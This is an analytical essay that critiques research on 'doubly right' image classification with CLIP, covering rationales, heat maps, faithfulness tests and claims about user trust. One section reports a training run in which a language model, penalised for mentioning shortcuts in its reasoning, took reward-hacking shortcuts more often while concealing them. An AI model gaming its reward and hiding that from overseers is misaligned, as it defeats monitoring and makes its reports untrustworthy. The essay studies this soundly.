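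Mao and colleagues observe that the adapted model sometimes gives a wrong label when the rationale is also wrong, and take this as a sign that the two are more consistent. They may be right, but a user who previously got a correct label with a wrong rationale now gets a wrong label as well. Among correctly labeled ImageNet+ photographs, the share with the accepted rationale rose from 1.6% to 14.3%. Part of that rise could be because the adapted model mislabels some harder photographs, which removes them from the correctly labeled group.

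A misprint makes the size of this loss unclear. The four outcomes must sum to 100%, but the printed ImageNet+ results for the why prompt sum to 58.33%. The paper gives WW as 25.34%, whereas the other three figures imply 67.01%. The printed number is almost identical to the label accuracy, 25.33%, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong column. The same mistake would explain why the results for transfer from ImageNet+ to CIFAR-100+ sum to 120.64%. The results for transfer from CIFAR-100+ to Food101+ sum to 86.07%, and three of those four figures repeat the main results for CIFAR-100+.

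On the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, Mao and colleagues report almost the same accuracy before and after, 59.16% and 59.20%. This is compatible with the loss on the benchmark, because the ordinary test scores only the category, while the benchmark label comes from a vote among sentences that must also fit a rationale. The why prompt probably leaves CLIP's object recognition intact but causes it to get more labels wrong when it has to choose a label and a reason together.

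### Choosing the rationale first

Rasekh, Ranjbar and colleagues (2024), in *ECOR*, make the same complaint, that the why prompt "significantly dropped classification accuracy". Their method, also called ECOR, has CLIP score rationales first and then labels given those rationales. For an image I, a category c and a rationale r, it looks for the combination that maximizes

P(c, r | I) = P(r | I) · P(c | r, I)

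The first factor comes from sentences of the form "There is [rationale] in the photo", and the second comes from the same "because" sentences as before. Training improves both factors.

With exact probabilities the order would not matter, because P(c | I) · P(r | c, I) gives the same product. Rasekh and colleagues argue for their order on the grounds that a rationale should help determine the label, not the reverse. CLIP's probabilities are rough estimates, so the order does matter in practice. ECOR was doubly right on 17.01% of SUN+ and 8.87% of ImageNet+, more than twice the why prompt's scores. It also recovered most of the lost label accuracy, with 40.26% of labels correct on SUN+ and 39.22% on ImageNet+. The why prompt stayed ahead on CIFAR-10+, at 70.82% against ECOR's 65.69%.

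One of their own comparisons raises doubts about the metric. They trained a variant that predicts the label and the rationale independently, so that the rationale plays no part in choosing the label. It beat ECOR on the four smaller data sets, for example by 36.81% to 30.25% on Food101+, and lost on the two larger ones. Rasekh and colleagues reject this variant because it is not explainable by their definition. The doubly right score gave it the higher mark all the same, so the score does not measure whether a label depends on the stated rationale. (A newer benchmark, by Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, compares the image regions behind a model's words with annotated ones, and the best model reached an average precision of only 31.2%.)

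### Several rationales per photograph

In 2025, Rasekh and his two co-authors changed both the data and the method. With human supervision, they ran an object detector on the benchmark's photographs to find more rationales from each category's list, which raised the average from one rationale per image to about three. Their version of ImageNet+ has 218,420 images, 994 categories and 4,158 rationales.

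The new score gives partial credit. If the model labels a photograph correctly and finds two of its three accepted rationales, the photograph adds two thirds to RR and one third to RW. This makes the test much less harsh than the original, although it still counts a true rationale as wrong if the detector missed it.

They also doubt that CLIP can interpret "because" as a condition. For an image x, Bayes' rule requires P(c | x) · P(r | c, x) to equal P(r | x) · P(c | r, x), so the ratio of the first product to the second should be 1. With probabilities from "because" sentences, the ratio was between 4.3 and 5.8 at the settings they consider most valid. With their own method, it was between 1.00 and 1.02.

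These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. At those settings, all options are almost equally probable, so with C categories and R rationales, P(c | x) is close to 1/C and P(r | x) is close to 1/R. If the two conditional probabilities come from the same "because" sentence, scored against the same list of alternatives, they cancel in the ratio and leave R/C. The statistics in the appendix of *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* fit this closely, which suggests that the test at these settings mostly measured the lengths of the two lists. Its version of CIFAR-10+ has 56 rationales and 10 categories, so R/C is 5.6, and the measured ratio was about 5.7. For SUN+, both figures are 4.3. At the sharpest setting, dividing out the list lengths leaves the new method's ratio closer to 1 on three of the four data sets and further from 1 on SUN+.

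The new method drops the word "because" and works with the vectors directly. It projects each category's vector onto the flat surface spanned by the image's vector and the vectors of the chosen rationales. It then predicts the category whose projection agrees best with the average direction of the image and the rationales. The method chooses rationales one at a time, each time taking the one that combines best with a label. It needs no training, and with no rationales it reduces to ordinary CLIP.

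These are the results on the new data. The method is untrained, while the why prompt was trained on the original single-rationale benchmark. Label accuracy is again RR plus RW.

| New version of | Doubly right, why prompt | Doubly right, new method | Label accuracy, why prompt | Label accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 36.94% | 41.18% | 97.56% | 98.47% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 17.99% | 22.56% | 88.01% | 68.68% |
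| Food101+ | 15.21% | 22.15% | 86.11% | 62.06% |
| Caltech101+ | 19.81% | 23.00% | 88.62% | 59.40% |
| SUN+ | 11.96% | 12.84% | 58.10% | 45.84% |
| ImageNet+ | 2.92% | 8.35% | 59.87% | 29.17% |

The new method selects better rationales on every data set but worse labels on all except the easiest. Training raises its scores on ImageNet+ to 12.61% doubly right and 41.47% correct labels, but its label accuracy is still well below the why prompt's. Rasekh and his co-authors claim to set a new standard for both classification accuracy and rationale quality, but their figures support only the claim about rationale quality.

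The why prompt's label accuracy on ImageNet+ is surprisingly high here, at 59.87% compared with 25.33% in 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later test uses fewer photographs and bases each vote on about three sentences instead of five. The training also differed, with a stated learning rate of 0.004, whereas Mao and colleagues used 10. The label accuracy lost in 2023 may therefore be due more to the training and scoring than to asking for a reason.

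## Whether robustness and rationales make a model trustworthy

Mao presents both remedies as steps toward AI that people can trust. In his dissertation abstract, he argues that neural networks fail under shifting distributions, unforeseen corruptions and worst-case conditions because they learn correlations without the right signals. He also says that users do not trust these networks because they are black boxes. He proposes using "context", which includes the internal structure of natural data and knowledge from outside the data. For example, knowledge of causal structure can direct a model to the right signals, and he expects this to also make models easier to interpret and control.

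He makes the same case in nearly the same words in *Reliable Machine Learning by Integrating Context* (2024), the abstract of a talk at Rutgers University, where he now works. In his last year as a doctoral student, he gave a talk at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute called *Reliable Machine Learning via Integrating Context*. Its abstract contains the argument about robustness but not the sentence about users' trust. In the 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues add that rationales "can largely improve user trust".

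The argument combines four claims, and each needs its own support:

- A model that uses the wrong evidence loses accuracy when conditions change.
- A model that becomes more accurate under changed conditions has begun to use better evidence.
- A model that gives a correct rationale used the evidence it names.
- Users have good reason to trust such a model.

### What accuracy can show

The colored digits strongly support the claim about lost accuracy, because accuracy collapsed when only the link between color and digit changed. A drop on ordinary photographs is harder to interpret, because even a classifier that relied entirely on shape would do worse when a snowstorm hid the shapes.

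It is riskier to infer from a gain in accuracy that a model uses better evidence. Suppose a classifier stops using hands to recognize ladles and starts using kitchen counters. It will score higher on a test that randomizes only the hands, although it has replaced one spurious correlation with another.

Mao and his co-authors recognize this problem in a rival method, Stylized ImageNet, which trains on photographs repainted in other styles. On the small ResNet-18 network, it improved the error score for damaged images from 87.16 to 80.83 but lowered accuracy on ObjectNet from 20.48% to 18.39%. In their 2021 paper, they conclude that its success on damaged images came from overfitting to correlations, not from learning causes. Yet they count GenInt's success on the same images as evidence of causal learning. GenInt improved on both tests, which is a fair reason to prefer it. But by their own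 reasoning, a gain on one changed test set is little indication of what evidence a model uses.

### Heat maps

Both causal papers use Grad-CAM heat maps to show the evidence more directly. The 2021 paper pairs the map of the misread broom with GenInt's map of the same image, which centers on the broom instead of the hand. The 2022 paper shows three maps per photograph: one for ordinary training, one for the part of the new network that receives only shuffled patches, and one for the full method. Mao and colleagues conclude that the full method captures the features that "predict the right thing for the right reason".

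These images are examples and don't show how often the maps fall on the object. Grad-CAM also explains one category at a time. The labels printed on the images suggest that each map explains the model's top prediction. If so, the first broom map shows which parts of the image favored "ladle", and the second shows which parts favored "broom". Two such maps could differ even if they came from the same network.

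The 2022 accuracy scores suggest a smaller change than the maps do. One test in that paper, from the ImageNet-9 benchmark, pairs objects with backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier. With three different pretrained representations, the causal method raised accuracy from 14.59% to 18.02%, from 20.00% to 20.42%, and from 27.73% to 29.41%. If the network had largely stopped using backgrounds, the gains would probably be much larger.

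By 2023, Mao and his co-authors were criticizing such maps themselves, writing that these explanations are often imprecise, take expertise to understand and "cannot be evaluated". Yet in the same paper they print heat maps, made with a different method, beside their rationales, and use the maps to conclude that the why prompt makes CLIP use the right part of the image. If nobody can evaluate the maps, they cannot support that conclusion. But the criticism is too sweeping, because a researcher can cover the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes.

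### A true reason that the model did not use

A correct rationale can also mislead, as when a model recognizes a ladle by the hand holding it but gives the bowl and long handle as its reason. CLIP's way of ranking sentences could produce this error even though one sentence supplies both the label and the reason.

To simplify, suppose that only the closest sentence counts and that its cosine is the sum of a category score and a rationale score. In a photograph of a hand holding a ladle, "ladle" scores 0.16 and "broom" scores 0.12, while "a deep bowl on a long handle" scores 0.14 and every other rationale scores less. The closest sentence therefore pairs "ladle" with the bowl and handle, for a total of 0.30, and the benchmark counts this as doubly right.

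Now suppose that half of the 0.16 for "ladle" came from the hand. If an editor removes the hand, the ladle sentence falls to 0.22 and the matching broom sentence stays at 0.26. The model now calls the object a broom but still gives a deep bowl on a long handle as its reason, because the hand determined the label and the bowl determined the rationale.

Removing the hand, and separately covering the bowl and handle, would distinguish this model from one that uses the right evidence:

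| Edit to the photograph | Model that uses the bowl and handle | Model that uses the hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ladle | Ladle |
| Hand removed | Ladle | Broom |
| Bowl and handle covered | Some other label | Ladle |

The test needs a control, because covering any part of a photograph can change a network's output. Suppose the probability of "ladle" falls from 0.90 to 0.86 when a gray patch covers the bowl and handle, and to 0.87 when a patch of the same size covers the wall. The named feature then accounts for a drop of only 0.01. The researcher should cover the bowl and handle both separately and together, since a model that uses both may still recognize the ladle when only one is covered.

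The 2023 doubly right paper contains no such test, and Mao has since acknowledged the gap. *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which Mao co-wrote, cites it among works where "the prediction might not be made based on the provided rationales".

The benchmark is still useful because it makes wrong rationales measurable, even though a right rationale means only that the model has passed this check. CLIP labeled a castle correctly but explained the label by a wading bird, and label accuracy alone counted that answer as fully correct. Users need to know when a rationale is wrong, because it shows that either the model's evidence or its explanation is faulty.

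### Tying each reason to part of the image

One way to make the label depend on the rationale is to give the model only the rationale to use. The model in the 2022 conference abstract works this way, using only approved attributes, and Mao and colleagues report that it generalizes better to ObjectNet. But an attribute detector may not detect what its name suggests. A detector called "long handle" could respond to hands, and the model would then rely on a spurious correlation that the detector's name hides.

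Li, Ma and Peng (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, try to tie each rationale to the right place in the image. Their opening example is a photograph in which CLIP correctly reports a red traffic light but relies on red balloons. They call a prediction "double-correct" if the label is right and its rationales rest on valid visual evidence. Their method has three parts:

1. GPT-4 writes a small tree of rationales for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A robin has a beak, for example, and the beak is yellow. The trees contain over 4,000 different rationales.
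2. A heat map for each rationale shows which patches of the image contribute most to the match between the image and that rationale's text.
3. Fine-tuning adds two constraints to CLIP's usual training. The visual evidence for different rationales in a category must be distinct, and all of it together must match the name of the category.

The second constraint keeps the model from separating the rationales in a meaningless way. Without it, accuracy on bird species fell from 56.0% to 25.8%.

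Li and colleagues compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of bird parts, dividing the area that a map and an outline share by the total area they cover. This overlap averaged 14.4% for CLIP and 21.9% for their model. For beaks alone, it rose from 3.1% to 10.1%. The maps of different rationales also became more distinct, with a score that rose from 0.420 to 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average label accuracy over nine data sets rose from 70.5% to 73.1%, whereas the why prompt often made labels worse.

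An overlap of 22% is still low. More importantly, a heat map for "yellow beak" shows where the model finds a yellow beak, not whether the beak led it to answer "robin". Li and colleagues also call their maps faithful because the maps outline whole objects more accurately than Grad-CAM's do, but an accurate outline doesn't show that a map is faithful. If a network recognized a bird by the water behind it, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly on outlining the bird.

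Another of their experiments comes closer to testing faithfulness. They had models choose the category whose list of descriptive concepts best fitted the image, then replaced the concepts with random strings of characters. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet went from 63.1% to 63.3%, so the content of the reasons made no difference. Their own model's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 68.3%, so the reasons did affect its labels, but only slightly.

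### Reading and editing internal features

In the paper that acknowledges the gap, Chen, Mao and their colleagues look inside CLIP instead of asking it for a reason. CLIP's image encoder represents patches of an image as vectors called tokens, and in every layer an operation called attention mixes information between them. The researchers switch off this mixing from a chosen layer onward, so that a token passes through the remaining layers alone. They then search a vocabulary they have supplied for the phrase closest to the result. In a photograph of cars, for instance, one token matched "wheels and tires".

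To check these readings, they covered the object that a token's phrase named and measured how far the phrase fell in the ranking. The ranking changed 40% to 120% more than when they covered random areas of the same total size, so the phrases depend on the objects they name.

They then edited the tokens to see whether CLIP's prediction changed. In two of the tests, they pasted a misleading word onto each photograph and blanked the tokens that matched phrases such as "text" or "word". In a third, they replaced the tokens for cars on a highway with tokens for airplanes. The table gives the share of images that received the intended label:

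| Images and intended label | No edit | Random tokens edited | Chosen tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests with the word "ocean" added, labeled "forest" | 1% | 17% | 98% |
| ImageNet photographs with a wrong category name added, labeled correctly | 54.0% | 51.8% | 89.2% |
| Highways with cars replaced by airplanes, labeled "airport" | 0% | 18% | 95% |

This is much better evidence about what a model uses than a heat map or a selected rationale, because the researchers changed the evidence and the prediction changed accordingly. The random edits show that merely disturbing the network does not have the same effect.

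A further experiment concerned a spurious correlation between gender and gray hair in photographs of celebrities. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's output was right about 99.67% of gray-haired men but only 15.85% of other men, and it made the opposite error with women. In effect it was labeling most men gray-haired and most women not. Chen and colleagues blanked every token in one layer whose phrase had nothing to do with hair, both in training and in testing. Accuracy on men without gray hair rose to 74.80%, and accuracy on women with gray hair rose from 19.68% to 66.56%. (They report no random edits for this experiment, which blanked about 44 tokens per image.)

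A researcher could use the same technique to settle the case of the ladle, by blanking the tokens that match "hand" and checking whether the model still gives the same label. Chen and colleagues did not try this on the doubly right benchmark. It would require someone to suspect the hand, or at least to include the word in the vocabulary, because the method always returns the nearest available phrase. Mao lists a 2024 paper with Chen and Vondrick, *SelfIE*, on interpreting internal vectors in language models.

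### Written reasoning in language models

Language models that write out their reasoning raise the same problem, and training can make it worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

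Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

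Training with the why prompt involves no such penalty, so this is not evidence that it teaches CLIP to hide anything. But it also rewards the stated rationale directly, without checking whether the label depends on it. Google's result shows that a model's statements can improve under this kind of pressure while its behavior gets worse.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) examines how effective and faithful reasoning is in models that judge whether an image is persuasive. Some of the rationales used to train these models give only evidence that the image persuades, and others include evidence that it doesn't. The doubly right sentences have no place for contrary evidence, so a model never has to mention a feature that counts against its label.

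### When users have reason to trust a model

The 2023 paper cites a single study for the claim that rationales improve trust, and it was published four decades before CLIP. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) examined what doctors thought of computer systems that give medical advice, because they believed that progress depended on understanding doctors' needs and expectations. They also mention a 1979 survey that found favorable attitudes, though the researchers who conducted it warned that physicians might be reluctant to accept the technology in clinical use. Research on attitudes can help show what doctors want from a computer, but it can't show that a sentence under an image label increases trust or that the model deserves it.

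More trust can be harmful when a model is wrong. Li and colleagues show GPT-4V, a model that answers questions about images, wrongly stating that a truck's door is closed. Its plausible explanation cites the line of the door and the position of the side mirror. A user who finds that explanation convincing is worse off than one who received only the wrong answer. To justify trust, rationales would have to help people accept correct labels and reject incorrect ones. The 2023 paper did not test this, because its participants only checked the benchmark's annotations.

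Its published scores do allow a related check, which is whether a right rationale makes a right label more likely. The table gives the share of correct labels among photographs where the model found the accepted rationale and among those where it did not. (The last row corrects the misprint in the ImageNet+ results.)

| Data set | CLIP, rationale found | CLIP, not found | Why prompt, rationale found | Why prompt, not found |
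|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 86% | 88% | 92% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 45% | 74% | 69% | 66% |
| Food101+ | 57% | 78% | 81% | 75% |
| Caltech101+ | 50% | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| SUN+ | 8% | 28% | 22% | 12% |
| ImageNet+ | 15% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

For plain CLIP, a right rationale goes with a lower chance of a right label on all six data sets, probably because the five closest sentences tend to repeat either one category with various rationales or one rationale with various categories. After training with the why prompt, a right rationale goes with a higher chance of a right label on all six, by 3 to 12 points. This result supports Mao and colleagues' view that the prompt makes labels and rationales more consistent, and it is better evidence for their claim about trust than the study they cite.

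The advantage is modest, however. On ImageNet+, about two thirds of the labels are still wrong when the rationale is right. A user would also have to judge the rationale without the benchmark's answer key.
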